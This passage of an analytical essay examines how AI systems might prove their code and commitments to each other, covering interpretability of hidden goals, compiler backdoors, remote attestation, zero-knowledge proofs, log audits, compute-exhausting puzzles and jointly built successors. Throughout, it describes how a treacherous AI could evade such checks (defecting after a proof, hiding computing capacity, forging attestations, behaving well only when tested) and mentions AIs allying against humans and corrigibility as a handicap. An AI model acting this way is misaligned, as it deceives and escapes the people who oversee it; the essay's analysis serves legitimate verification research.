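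This suggests that full disclosure is much more useful than conversation, and that a prover should disclose its training data too. But three successes can't establish a low error rate. A method that misses 60% of hidden goals would still succeed three times out of three about 6% of the time, and the disarmament bargain needs a check that no more than about one liar in a hundred can pass. The people who planted this goal also weren't trying to defeat the teams' specific tools, as a treacherous prover would.

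Interpretability can also help when a model behaves well because it recognises a test. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes internal signals associated with that recognition. When researchers suppressed these signals, the model behaved somewhat worse in some of the tests. A verifier that runs a copy of the prover's network could suppress such signals too, and would learn more than from the copy's good behaviour alone.

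All of this is evidence, and for a bargain with a threshold of one half it might be enough. It falls short of proof because researchers observe the network only on inputs they have chosen, and may miss behaviour that other inputs would trigger. Their tools also replace the network with a simpler approximation, which could leave out the part that would make the network betray the verifier. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can find certain hidden behaviours, even with full access to the weights. A verifier therefore has reason to ask who trained a network and who watched the training, as well as what the network contains.

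### The MRI objection

Sceptics conclude that the hope of mutual inspection comes from an older idea of what AI would be like. They compare two AIs reading each other's code to two people trying to cooperate by looking at each other's MRI scans.

Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* gives the fullest version of this argument. Early writers on AI safety often assumed that advanced AIs would rest on an explicit theory of intelligence, so their designs would be elegant and perhaps transparent to any equally intelligent reader. Instead, progress has come mostly from training ever larger systems in ever more complex environments. If this continues, even superhuman AIs may be as opaque to one another as people are. They may be more so, because AIs with different training lack the shared evolutionary history that adapted humans for living together. People could therefore turn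 out to be better than AIs at showing that they are honest.

Even a more intelligent AI may not be able to understand what a neural network does from its full description. The human brain has tens of billions of neurons, and Leskelä points out that researchers still can't explain most of what a tiny worm does with its 302, despite having the full wiring diagram and studying it for years.

The comparison with MRI scans understates how closely a verifier can examine a network. A scan gives a blurred picture of blood flow or tissue, and even the worm's wiring diagram does not record how strongly each connection acts. Someone with a network's weights has every number exactly, and can copy the network, run it on any input, stop it halfway and change one part to see what happens. Marks and colleagues' teams depended on this kind of access. But the sceptics are right that a verifier can have unlimited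 access to a language model without understanding it well enough, at present, to say how it will behave in every situation that a bargain might involve.

If they are right about advanced AIs too, that should not reassure humans much. The essay *a common sense case for mutually misaligned agis allying* accepts that AIs might come to trust each other by inspecting code, but holds that they could ally against humans without doing so.

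### Redesign and delegation

The usual reply is that an AI can change after training. Leskelä considers a future in which the first advanced AIs are bad at making credible promises despite their other abilities. Because trust would let them gain from trade, they redesign themselves or build successors that others can read. Mutual inspection would then still happen, but later.

Some evidence suggests that training can produce more readable networks. *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes language models trained with most of their weights forced to zero, so that each unit has only a few connections. For several simple tasks, the researchers could isolate and explain the small part of the network that performed the task. Forcing weights to zero made a network of a given size less capable. Larger networks improved this trade-off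 between capability and readability, but the researchers could not yet keep them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

Kaulen's image classifiers involve a similar trade-off. One labels 57% of pictures correctly, far below what ordinary networks achieve on the same pictures. It is both correct and provably stable on only 35%. An AI that competes with others might not accept such losses throughout its mind, but it could accept them in a small part that handles bargains.

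Leskelä doubts that this part could be isolated. In a complex world, an AI's judgement about one matter draws on the rest of what it knows. An untrustworthy AI could also misuse a trustworthy module, for example by giving a negotiating module false information about whether the other side has paid.

A redesign also doesn't prove the exclusivity claim, because the old version may already have copied itself to another machine or paid someone to reverse the bargain later. It is risky for the prover too, because a prover that doesn't fully understand its own network can't be sure that a more readable successor will have the same goals.

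An AI can avoid redesigning itself by handing the decision to a simple program that the verifier can read, such as the payment gate. Leskelä gives the example of a system the Soviet Union apparently built during the Cold War, which could launch a nuclear counterattack in response to sensor readings with very little human involvement. Simple rules respond badly to events their designers did not foresee. For example, unusual weather has brought nuclear forces close to launching by mistake. Leskelä expects most interesting agreements to be too complicated for such a mechanism, which suits destructive threats better than trade.

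A more capable delegate could handle a more complicated bargain. Economists have studied companies that appoint managers with goals different from the owners', such as staying in a market whatever it costs. This can deter competitors, but only if they believe that the manager has that goal and that the owners won't interfere. If the delegate is another large neural network, it is as opaque to the verifier as the original. Leskelä suggests training a delegate for a single bargain, in a way that lets the other side observe the details.

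The delegate's owner remains opaque in every case, and how much this matters depends on the promise. If one of the charitable funds moves its whole $10,000 into an account from which only the payment gate can spend, the owner can't reach the money whatever it plans, so the verifier mainly has to check the account and the gate. An AI that promises never to attack can build a readable program that never attacks, but it can't hand over its own ability to attack in the same way. Unless it also gives up its weapons and the means of making more, the exclusivity claim remains unproved.

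## Showing that the code shown is the code that runs

Suppose one of the charitable funds sends the other the source code of its payment gate, with a valid proof that this code pays only for climate work. The other fund still doesn't know whether this code controls the payments. The machine that makes them runs numeric instructions, which a compiler may have produced from different source code. To establish the identity claim, the verifier has to find out whether those instructions match the source code it was sent and whether the prover's machine is running them.

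### From source code to machine instructions

The machine instructions that run can differ from the source code, even if everybody reads the source code carefully. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) explains how a compiler could do something that isn't in its own source code. The C compiler is written in C, so programmers compile each new version with the previous one, which can pass on information that is no longer in the source code.

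Thompson's harmless example is "\v", a code for the vertical tab character. To add it to the language, a programmer writes in the compiler's source that \v means character number 11, and compiles that once. The programmer can then replace the 11 in the source with \v itself, because the compiled compiler already contains the number. Every later compiler built this way also contains the 11, even though it no longer appears in the source.

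Malicious instructions can survive in the same way. Thompson altered a compiler so that whenever it compiled the login program of the Unix operating system, it added a second password that he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added another alteration that inserted both whenever the compiler compiled itself. He could then compile this version once, install it and restore the clean source. Anyone who compiled that source with the installed compiler would get another corrupted compiler.

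A prover using this trick could send honest source code for both its payment gate and its compiler, and the verifier could prove both correct, but the compiled gate might still pay the wrong people. Thompson concluded that nobody can trust code they did not entirely write themselves, and added that the same trick works in the layers below the compiler, down to the processor's built-in code.

The verifier can compile the source itself and compare the result with the prover's file. This requires a reproducible build. *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026) defines a build as reproducible if anybody with the same source, build environment and instructions can recreate the same file bit for bit. Many builds fail this test for mundane reasons. The most common is that the compiler writes the date and time into the file, and the second most common is that it writes the name of the folder where the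 build took place.

Programmers have removed most of these obstacles from some large projects. In May 2026, Debian, a free operating system made of tens of thousands of packages, began blocking new packages that others can't reproduce and existing ones that stop being reproducible, as Gevers announced in *bits from the release team* (2026). According to Levsen, volunteers could by then exactly rebuild 97.2% of the next Debian release for ordinary PC processors, although 512 source packages still failed. The developers of the programming language Go had to remove ten sources of variation from their compiler and its companion tools. *Reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026) reports that Andrew Ayer has since independently checked more than 2,672 builds of these tools, and that every one matched.

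For a neural network, the file must include the weights, which a compiler cannot rebuild. To reproduce them, the verifier would have to repeat the whole training process on hardware that rounds every number in the same way. In practice, it has to take the weights as they are and judge them by the methods of the previous section.

### Compiling the compiler twice

Everybody who rebuilds a program with the same corrupted compiler gets the same corrupted file, so reproducible builds don't expose Thompson's trick. In 1998 Henry Spencer suggested a test that does. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, worked out the conditions under which the test works and proved that it does. In the simplest case, the suspect compiler was made by compiling its own source with an earlier copy of itself. The verifier needs a second compiler, T, for the same language.

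1. The verifier uses T to compile the suspect compiler's source. Call the result X.
2. It uses X to compile the same source again. Call the result Y.
3. It compares Y with the suspect compiler's file, bit for bit.

X will not match the suspect file, because two compilers rarely translate a program into the same instructions. But X should behave the same way. Wheeler compares this to compiling a program that prints the sum of 2 and 2. Two compilers will produce different files, but both files will print 4. Here the program is a compiler, and its output is another compiler. If the suspect is a faithful translation of the source, then it and Y are both what the source's own rules produce when applied to the source, so they must be identical. If the suspect contains Thompson's additions, Y will lack them and the two files will differ.

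The test assumes that the compiler always gives the same output for the same input, and that T does not contain the same additions. T can be slow, and it can have bugs as long as they don't affect how it compiles this one source. Wheeler tried the method on four compilers, including GCC, which is heavily used in industry, and a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler. He also pointed out that T could be a secret compiler that nobody releases. An AI could go further and write T after it receives the prover's files, so the prover would have no chance to corrupt it.

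A match shows that the suspect compiler corresponds to its source, but someone still has to check the source for malicious code. For a program as small as the payment gate, the two funds could avoid compilers, since proof-carrying code also works with proofs about machine instructions.

### Asking the chip

The verifier can now use a file's hash to connect a proof about a text to that particular file. The hash is a short number that anyone with the file can compute. Changing a single character of the file gives a completely different hash, and for a good hash function, nobody knows how to find two files with the same hash.

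The verifier must still learn whether the prover's machine has loaded that file. The usual method is remote attestation, in which the verifier checks a signed statement from the machine at a distance. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues describe the general scheme in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, written for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. A chip in the machine holds the private key used to sign the statement, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

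| Step | What happens | The lie it is meant to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge | The verifier sends a fresh random number | Replaying an answer from last week |
| Measurement | Each layer of software takes the hash of the next layer before starting it | Loading an unrecorded program |
| Signature | The chip signs the hashes and the random number with its private key | Making up the hashes |
| Certificate | The chip's maker vouches that the key belongs to a genuine chip | Signing with a homemade key |
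| Comparison | The verifier compares the hashes with those of the published build | Running a different version |

The measurement begins with code that the factory fixed permanently in the machine. This code hashes the bootloader, a small program that starts the operating system, and stores the result where the bootloader can't change it. The bootloader then hashes and records the core of the operating system, which hashes and records the program that will decide the bargain. A tampered layer can record false hashes for the layers above it, but the layer below has already recorded the tampered layer's own hash. Nothing measures the first layer, called a root of trust, so the verifier has to trust the maker's claims about it.

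A liar could get through the steps in the table by forwarding the challenge to another machine that really is running the promised program, then returning that machine's answer as its own. Birkholz and colleagues therefore require a secure link between the evidence and the environment it describes. For example, the promised program can create a new pair of keys when it starts. The chip includes the public key in the statement it signs, and the verifier encrypts everything it sends afterwards so that only the program with the matching private key can read it.

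If every check succeeds and the chip is sound, the verifier knows that it is talking to the program in this file, and that a genuine chip of this make loaded it. The random number shows only that the chip signed after the challenge arrived. The chip may have hashed the file at start-up months earlier, and somebody may have exploited a bug in the running program since then. The machine's state may also change just after the chip signs. The verifier could repeat the challenge every minute, but a prover can defect in much less time than that.

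### Two AIs attest to each other

Both funds can run this procedure at the same time. Each sends the other a random number. Each machine returns a signed statement with its hashes and its program's new public key, and each fund compares the hashes with those of a build it compiled itself and a proof it checked. The two programs then open an encrypted channel and carry out the bargain.

One side has to send its statement first, and Birkholz and colleagues note that at least one side's evidence must be safe to show to a party it doesn't yet trust. Here the risk is small, because a hash reveals almost nothing to someone who doesn't already have the file, and a statement about which program is running doesn't commit that program to cooperate. If the first fund sends its statement and gets no reply, its program doesn't pay. After both checks succeed, the order of payment matters less than it usually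 does between strangers. The first fund can safely pay first if the second fund's program provably pays as soon as it receives confirmation of that payment, and if nobody can replace the program in between.

Each fund also has to trust the company that made the other's chip. People can often take that trust for granted, because a few companies make most server processors. But an AI that makes its own chips also issues their certificates, which are then no better evidence than the AI's own claims.

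Two parties with no maker in common could try to identify the hardware by its speed. The verifier writes a program that takes 10 seconds on the chip the prover claims to have, and at least 20 on any imitation the verifier knows about. If the right answer arrives after 10.5 seconds, the prover either ran the program on the real chip or has a faster imitation. The verifier needs to understand the chip in great detail to write such a program. The extra half second is also long enough to send a message to the other side of the world and back, so the answer may come from a genuine chip elsewhere that has no part in the decision.

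### When the prover owns the hardware

Attestation was designed mainly for cases where the person holding the machine is not the attacker. For example, a bank wants to know whether a virus has infected a customer's computer, or a company wants to rent a server without letting other customers or a corrupted operating system read its data. Birkholz and colleagues observe that someone with physical possession of a device can attack it, so people may trust a machine on their own premises but not one that belongs to someone else. When two AIs bargain, the machine each one needs to check always belongs to the other side.

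Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* reports that in 2025, researchers with physical access to servers defeated the protections of the main manufacturers' current chips. The manufacturers didn't dispute the results. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that its protections do not cover this type of physical attack. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning a fix.

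This position is defensible for the manufacturers' usual customers. A large cloud company would risk its whole business by tampering with its own servers, and it locks its buildings against everyone else. A treacherous AI in a one-time encounter has no business to lose and can spend as long as it wants alone with its machine. If it obtains the private key from one genuine chip, it can sign a statement claiming to run any program it chooses, and the maker's certificate will still be valid.

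The strength of attestation as evidence therefore depends on the fraction f of liars who can do this. Suppose the verifier initially thinks the prover is equally likely to be lying or honest, and that half of all liars can forge a statement. By the formula 1/(1 + f), a valid statement raises the probability of honesty to two thirds, which is enough for the original game but far short of the 99/100 needed for disarmament. If the prover is a highly capable AI with its own laboratory, the verifier should perhaps assume that f is close to 1, in which case the statement is almost no evidence of honesty.

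The verifier can reduce its risk by accepting only particular devices instead of trusting every chip from a given maker. Birkholz and colleagues describe this as a way to limit trust to machines that someone has examined. The two AIs would then have to inspect or build the hardware together.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, launched in 2024 to handle AI requests too demanding for a phone, shows how far attestation can go when the owner cooperates. Apple records the hash of every software release for the service's servers in a public log that it can add to but not rewrite, and it lets outside researchers examine the software. A phone encrypts its request so that only servers whose attested software appears in the log can read it. Apple could not quietly install a version that copies users' messages, because phones would not send requests to it unless Apple had first published that version's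 hash.

Apple also designs the chips, issues their certificates and owns the buildings, so the log doesn't help a user who suspects Apple itself of forging attestations. Apple has tried to address this by taking detailed images of the servers' components before sealing them and having an outside observer monitor the process, but the user then has to trust the observer and the images. The arrangement is a real improvement for the many users who worry more about a careless employee or a later change of policy than about a company-wide conspiracy. Two AIs that suspect each other of such a conspiracy would need much stronger evidence.

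### Proving a computation without showing the program

Cryptography offers a kind of evidence that doesn't depend on who owns the hardware. The prover publishes c, the hash of its program, and so commits itself to that program without showing it. Later it receives an input x, returns an output y, and supplies a short proof of this statement:

there is a program W whose hash is c, and W outputs y when given x.

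The verifier learns only that the statement is true and nothing else about W. Cryptographers have known since 1985 that such zero-knowledge proofs are possible. *These researchers are terrified of A.I* (Weiss, 2023) describes an application to Twitter's recommendation system. Twitter had published the code that ranks posts but kept the model's weights secret, partly because they contained private data. Daniel Kang showed how the company could prove that it had ranked a user's posts with the promised model without revealing the weights.

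It may seem impossible to check a long computation without repeating it, but random checks make this possible. Most of a neural network's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are square or rectangular tables of numbers. Suppose the prover claims that A times B equals C, where each matrix has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Repeating the calculation in the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications. In the 1970s Rūsiņš Freivalds found a shortcut. The verifier picks a random column of 4,096 numbers, r, and tests whether

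A(Br) = Cr.

This takes only about 50 million multiplications, because each step multiplies a matrix by a single column. If C is correct, the two sides are always equal. Suppose the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime p, and the verifier picks each entry of r at random from 0 to p − 1. Then the probability that the two sides are equal when C is wrong is at most 1/p, which is less than one in a billion billion for a p of about 2^61.

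Freivalds's test requires the verifier to have all three matrices. Zero-knowledge systems use related random tests and add cryptography that makes the prover commit to its numbers before it learns the random challenge, hides those numbers from the verifier, and combines all the tests into one proof.

The prover does most of the computing. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, reported that the methods of the time could handle networks the size of GPT-2, an early language model, using 10 to 20 times the computing resources needed to run them. In 2024, researchers at the University of Waterloo presented zkLLM, a system that could prove a run of a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes, producing a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. In 2025, another system, zkGPT, proved a run of GPT-2 in under 25 seconds. These figures are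 hard to compare because they depend on the hardware and on how much text the model reads. A good graphics processor could run the 13-billion-weight model once in well under a second, so a 15-minute proof takes roughly a thousand times as long or more.

These proofs take too much computation for an AI to prove everything it thinks, but it might well use one for the single decision that settles a large bargain. A program as small as the payment gate would need far less computation. The AI could also combine this method with a proof of the property claim. Checking a formal proof is itself a computation, so a prover could show that the hidden program with hash c comes with a valid proof that it cooperates with cooperators, without revealing either the program or the proof.

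But a prover can carry out a computation without acting on it. If the output y is "cooperate", the prover can send the proof and then defect, as Stiennon's AI does with its decoy. Proving every step of the program's reasoning wouldn't help, because the prover defects after the program has run.

The difficulty disappears when something outside the prover's control acts on the proof directly. The two funds could each place $10,000 in a blockchain account controlled by a public program that pays out only when it receives a valid proof of what the committed programs decided. Neither fund could then take its money back by ignoring its own program. This works for money and other things that a blockchain can hold, but an AI that promises not to attack could not deposit its weapons in the same way, because no blockchain controls them. Using a blockchain also carries risks. Sun and colleagues describe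 how the operators who order a blockchain's transactions can look at them first, simulate the results and insert their own transactions to profit.

### Sampling the logs

A method that takes less computation is for the prover to log the input and output of each step of its computation, and for the verifier to repeat some of the steps. The prover has to send a hash of the whole log before it finds out which steps the verifier will choose, because otherwise it could correct only those.

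Suppose the log has 10,000 steps, the prover has falsified 100 of them, and the verifier repeats a random 5%. The chance that the verifier misses all 100 is about 0.95^100, or 0.6%. This audit works well for a service that would have to cheat often to gain anything. But a treacherous AI might need to falsify only one step, which the same audit would miss 95% of the time. A verifier that started with even odds that the AI was honest would have to repeat about 99% of the log to reach the 99/100 probability required for disarmament. If the verifier knows which step decides the bargain, it can repeat that one, but the same gap between computing and acting remains.

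Audits also happen after the fact. Sun and colleagues found that most real systems in 2023 monitored agents and fined them afterwards, because that took far fewer resources than proving every computation. They considered this inadequate when a single betrayal can be extremely profitable, and mentioned $20 million in losses from incidents where someone exploited this.

If there is no log, the verifier can test statistically whether answers come from the promised model. A language model can answer the same question in different ways, but each model's answers form their own pattern over many samples. In 2024, Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin developed a test that compares samples from a service with samples from the published model. They set it to flag an honest service 5% of the time. With an average of ten answers per question, it detected typical alterations in a median of 77.4%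 of trials. They applied it to 31 commercial services that claimed to run Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers whose pattern differed from that of the weights Meta had published.

Suppose again that half of all provers are honest. An honest prover passes this test 95% of the time and a prover with an altered model passes 22.6% of the time, so a pass raises the probability of honesty to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.226), or about 81%. The verifier could raise it further with more questions. But the companies that failed probably compressed the model to save money, and they did so for every customer. A prover that uses the promised model for every test question and ignores it only in the final decision will pass no matter how many questions the verifier asks.

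### What agent protocols certify

Software agents already meet on the internet, and companies have written protocols for these meetings. In the Agent2Agent protocol, which Google introduced in 2025, each agent publishes an "agent card" with its name, skills, network address and login methods. The publisher can sign the card, and a valid signature shows that the holder of a certain key issued it and that nobody has altered it since.

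This doesn't identify a program, because the publisher can put a new model behind the same address, or rewrite the model's instructions, without changing the card. The charitable fund whose owner added "until their money arrives" to the model's prompt would still have the same card.

A lasting key is still useful among agents that meet repeatedly, because it lets them build reputations, and a company that signs for its agents can be sued if they cheat. Neither helps the two strangers, who will never meet again and have no court to turn to. A protocol could help them more if it also carried attestation. Birkholz and colleagues describe how a machine could include its evidence in the certificate it presents when it opens a secure connection, so that the other side would learn about its software together with its key. The evidence would be no more trustworthy than the hardware that signed it.

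### Using up the spare computing power

A signed hash, a zero-knowledge proof or an audited log can show that a certain program ran, but none of them can show that it was the only one that ran.

One proposal is to leave the prover no spare computing power to run anything besides the agreed program. Suppose the prover has 100 units of computing power and the program needs 60. The verifier sets a puzzle that takes the other 40, and repeats it for as long as the agreement must hold.

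The puzzle has to be hard to solve and easy to check, and hash functions provide one. The verifier sends a fresh random number and asks for texts that begin with it and whose hashes start with 32 zeros in binary. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find such a text is to try one after another, which takes about 4.3 billion attempts on average. The verifier can check each text by hashing it once. If one unit of computing power makes a billion attempts per second, 40 units will find about 5,590 solutions in ten minutes.

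Suppose the prover secretly diverts 10 of the 40 units to a second program. It will then find only about 4,190 solutions in ten minutes. Luck typically changes the ten-minute total by about 75, so the verifier would almost certainly notice. Diverting a single unit would reduce the total by only about 140, which could be bad luck. But over 100 minutes the shortfall would grow to about 1,400, while the effect of luck would grow only to about 240, so the verifier would eventually notice this too.

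These calculations depend on the verifier having the right figures for the prover's capacity and for the resources that the program and the puzzle require. The prover has a reason to misstate all of these figures.

| Situation | True capacity | Used by the program | Used by the puzzle | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The verifier's figures are right | 100 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| The prover has hidden machines | 150 | 60 | 40 | 50 |
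| The prover solves the puzzle twice as efficiently | 100 | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| The program needs less than the prover claimed | 100 | 45 | 40 | 15 |

The prover can easily hide capacity by disconnecting some machines or running them slowly whenever the verifier is measuring. It may also know a faster way to solve the puzzle than the verifier does. Hash puzzles are especially vulnerable to this because bitcoin miners solve very similar puzzles with chips made only for that purpose. One modern mining machine makes more than 100 trillion attempts per second, and the whole puzzle above needs only 40 billion. A prover with one such machine could meet the verifier's demand using a tiny fraction of the machine's capacity, leaving all 40 units free.

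The verifier could choose a puzzle that needs a lot of memory, which gives specialised chips less of an advantage, or require the prover to use standard hardware with a known speed. It would then need an inspection to confirm that the prover has no other hardware.

Even when the arrangement works, the prover wastes 40% of its computing power, and if the two AIs check each other this way, both do. An AI with no spare capacity would also struggle to respond to an attack from its counterpart or anyone else. It might accept these drawbacks for the few minutes of an important negotiation. Over a longer period, the arrangement works better when one side is much stronger and can impose the puzzle on the other, perhaps while offering protection in return.

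The puzzle is also a better defence against betrayals that need a lot of computing power. A prover that wanted to run a second large AI to plan a war would need many units, and a shortage could prevent it. But cancelling a bank transfer takes almost no computing power, and the owner of a charitable fund could do it by telephone.

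## Building a new machine while both sides watch

Attestation and audits are weak evidence when the prover owns the machine. Two AIs could avoid this problem by building a new machine together and giving it control over whatever they are bargaining about. Each AI would watch every step of the construction, so it would know which program the machine runs.

### Trading or merging

Dai (2008) described joint construction in *trade or merge?*, a message to SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. He had posted a message called "prove your source code" to the same list two days earlier, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*.

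Dai compared two AIs that want to cooperate with two companies in the same position. If the companies trade, they have to bargain and enforce their contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems, but the owners must keep making sure that managers and employees act in the owners' interests.

Two AIs might avoid this continuing effort by creating a third AI whose goal is a weighted average of their own, and giving it all their information and property. They would have to check only once, while building it, that it pursues the agreed goal. Dai thought this check would be much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running.

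The two charitable funds could merge by handing their combined $20,000 to a new AI that gives equal weight to each fund's values. Neither fund could then defect, because it would have no money left to spend. A dollar spent on climate work is worth 2 units to each fund, for an average of 2. A dollar spent on one town's streets is worth 3 units to one fund and nothing to the other, for an average of 1.5. The new AI therefore spends everything on climate work, and each fund gets 40,000 units, the same as if both had cooperated.

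Merging solves the enforcement problem, but the funds still have to bargain over the weights. If the first fund's values have weight w, a dollar spent on its streets is worth 3w to the new AI. When w is more than 2/3, this exceeds 2, and the AI spends all $20,000 on the first town. The first fund then gets 60,000 units and the second gets nothing, when it could have had 30,000 by keeping its money.

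Dai suggested that a society of AIs might keep merging until only one was left. He also considered minds that can't merge but can rewrite themselves. A group of them could adopt a common goal if a trusted third party checked that every member had done so. This process might stop when two groups remained, because no third party would be left to check them.

### Why proving and merging need the same technology

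Dai credited Tim Freeman with the idea of using joint construction to prove an AI's source code. In Freeman's version, an AI agrees to let a new machine replace it. The other AI watches the construction and sees which source code goes into the machine. The old AI then transfers everything it controls to the new machine and shuts down.

In 2009 Dai argued that two AIs meeting for the first time would each have to rebuild themselves like this while the other watched. Merging takes the same technology, which he called "secure joint construction", and the only difference is that the AIs build one machine instead of two. In both cases, each side must be able to see what goes into a new machine, and the old AIs' resources must end up under new control.

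He also thought the two methods let AIs do the same things. If two rebuilt AIs would reach some outcome by reading each other's code, a single machine could reach it by running both programs and making both moves. Conversely, two rebuilt AIs could each run a copy of a joint program and carry out one side's part of it, much as Tennenholtz's programs do.

The methods differ in what they reveal. An AI that rebuilds itself has to show its own code. If it is a large neural network, the counterpart will be certain which program is running but unable to understand it, which establishes the identity claim but not the property claim. Two AIs that build a third can both remain unreadable, since only the third AI's program matters.

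### A game with a construction service

A sceptical reader asked Dai for a formal model that a programmer could run as a tournament between two simple programs. The model had to work without comparing source code, and it had to cover AIs that want to agree but can't establish this by analysing each other, a possibility that Rice's theorem leaves open.

Dai first described the idea informally. One AI proposes a program for making joint decisions, the other makes a counter-proposal, and they bargain until they agree. They then build a machine that runs the agreed program, transfer their resources to it and shut down. The reader worried that an informal account could hide mistakes, so Dai turned it into a game that included a construction service.

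1. Each player sends the service a program.
2. The service builds one machine for each distinct program it receives.
3. Each player decides whether to transfer its resources to a machine, which then makes that player's move.
4. The machines and any players that kept their resources play the prisoner's dilemma.

The agreed program, J, cooperates if both players have transferred their resources to it and otherwise defects. If both players submit J, the service builds one machine, and their payoffs depend on who transfers. The table assumes that a player who keeps its resources then defects, which is its best move.

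| | Player 2 transfers | Player 2 holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 transfers** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Player 1 holds back** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

When both players transfer, neither can gain by doing something else. A player who doesn't transfer gets 1 instead of 2. A player who submits a different program does no better, because the service then builds two machines, and J defects when it controls only one player's move.

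Nobody transferring is also an equilibrium, because a player gains nothing by transferring alone. But this equilibrium is fragile, because if there is any chance q that the other player will transfer, transferring earns 1 + q on average and holding back earns 1. Transferring is also safe. A player who transfers alone still gets 1, because J defects on their behalf, whereas a lone cooperator in the original game gets 0.

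The service compares texts, so the model doesn't fully meet the reader's demand. If one player adds a comment to J, the service builds two machines and both defect. But the players can agree on the exact text beforehand, and it doesn't have to resemble their own code. So two AIs can submit the same short program even if they could never prove their good intentions to each other.

The model assumes that the service is honest and that a transfer is complete. If the second player could appear to transfer its resources while secretly keeping control of its move, J would cooperate on the first player's behalf, and the second player could defect and get 3. The first player should therefore transfer only if the second player's transfer is more likely than not to be genuine, the same threshold as for trusting a program that the counterpart shows.

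### Whether the old problem comes back

Some sceptics conclude that joint construction achieves nothing, because each AI must then trust the new machine instead of the other AI. If an AI could deceive a verifier about its own program, perhaps it could also deceive the verifier about the new machine's program.

The usual reply is that the new machine is much easier to check. When a verifier inspects an existing AI, the prover controls the building and may have prepared for years. The prover also risks exposing its secrets to a spy. On neutral ground, each AI can bring its own instruments, and neither has more access than the other. They can also choose a program that is easy to read. If they build only the payment gate, a short proof establishes the property claim, and the identity claim depends on what happens at a construction site that both sides can see.

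This reply is convincing for small programs and simple hardware, provided neither AI is much better than the other at hiding things. Leskelä expects AIs with different histories to have different blind spots, so one might still trick the other. A cautious AI could insist on a design so simple that it could have written it without help.

The sceptics are harder to answer if the new machine needs advanced chips. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues on how states could check one another's AI, explains that nobody knows how to examine the tens of billions of transistors in such a chip without destroying it. There is also no known way to prove that two chips are identical, so opening one doesn't guarantee anything about the next.

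Taking apart a random sample of chips has the same weakness as repeating a random sample of a log. If the two AIs take apart 100 of their 1,000 chips and a cheat needs to alter only one, they will miss the altered chip 90% of the time.

The AIs could use older chips instead. Harack and colleagues note that people can reliably image single-layer chips with much larger components, although such chips would be slower. A slow chip is good enough for a payment gate but probably not for an AI meant to replace two highly capable ones. To use faster chips, the AIs would have to watch the chips being made too, which would reveal any secret manufacturing methods. Harack and colleagues expect chip companies and their governments to strongly resist this.

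### What the old AIs keep back

Watching the construction does not establish the exclusivity claim, because even if both AIs know exactly what they have built, one may have kept a copy of itself or some hidden resources.

How much a hidden reserve matters depends on the bargain. If the first charitable fund secretly keeps x dollars for its own streets, the new AI has 20,000 − x to spend on climate work, which gives the second fund 2(20,000 − x) units. As long as x is less than 5,000, this is more than the 30,000 units the second fund would get on its own, so it needs only a rough idea of how much money the first fund has. But in a disarmament agreement, a single hidden weapon might do almost as much damage as a full arsenal.

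Defenders of the proposal reply that the old AIs don't have to shut down, because the new machine will outcompete them. If each AI starts with 100 units of resources and secretly keeps 10, the new machine has 180 units, 18 times as many as either old AI. That advantage could be enough in a long economic contest, but it gives less protection when a weaker party can win by striking first, which is what most worries the sceptics.

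The United Nations shows how far an incomplete transfer can go. States set it up, fund it and watch it closely, but they kept their armies, so it has to rely on its members to enforce its decisions. It can still be useful to them, but not in the way J is useful to its players.

An AI could also have altered its surroundings before construction began. Leskelä points out that even a thorough inspection of an agent's internal structure would not reveal this. If the AI has set a weapon to launch next year, the exclusivity claim is false, and if it has arranged for someone to cut the new machine's power, so is the persistence claim. Leskelä thinks requiring each side to disclose everything relevant about its circumstances would be impossibly strict, because even tiny differences between two agents' beliefs could matter.

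Distance also makes the persistence claim harder to support. If the two AIs' resources are far apart, one machine may not be able to manage them all, and the AIs would need to build a second copy. One copy might then operate in territory that one AI controls, where it could be as vulnerable to tampering as any other machine there. Joint construction works best when the AIs can move everything covered by the bargain to one guarded place.

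### Agreeing on a design

Two AIs with opposed goals may be unable to agree on a successor. Even perfect proofs of all four claims would not answer this objection, because it concerns bargaining. Defenders reply that agreeing on a technology is easier than agreeing on goals, because one machine can serve many purposes. They are probably right about something like the payment gate, but a full merger also requires agreement on goals.

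A weighted average may also be the wrong kind of goal. Dai proposed averaging the two AIs' beliefs as well as their values, but this can rule out deals that both AIs want. Suppose each fund cares only about its own town's streets, and one is 90% sure it will rain tomorrow while the other is 90% sure it won't. If they bet their combined $20,000 on the weather, each expects 54,000 units, compared with 30,000 from an even split. A new AI with averaged beliefs thinks rain is 50% likely, so it values the bet at 30,000 units, the same as the even split, and has no reason to honour the bet even though both funds would want it to.

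*Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* describes a problem for corrigible AIs, which let humans shut them down or change how they work. If an AI's makers kept this power over its successors, they could change the merged machine, which would undermine the persistence claim. A counterpart that isn't corrigible would then seemingly have to refuse the merger. Dai worries that safety methods may therefore put an AI at a disadvantage if its rivals can merge freely. As a possible compromise, the makers could give up control only over a small joint machine that handles one bargain.

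### An arbitrator that only checks promises

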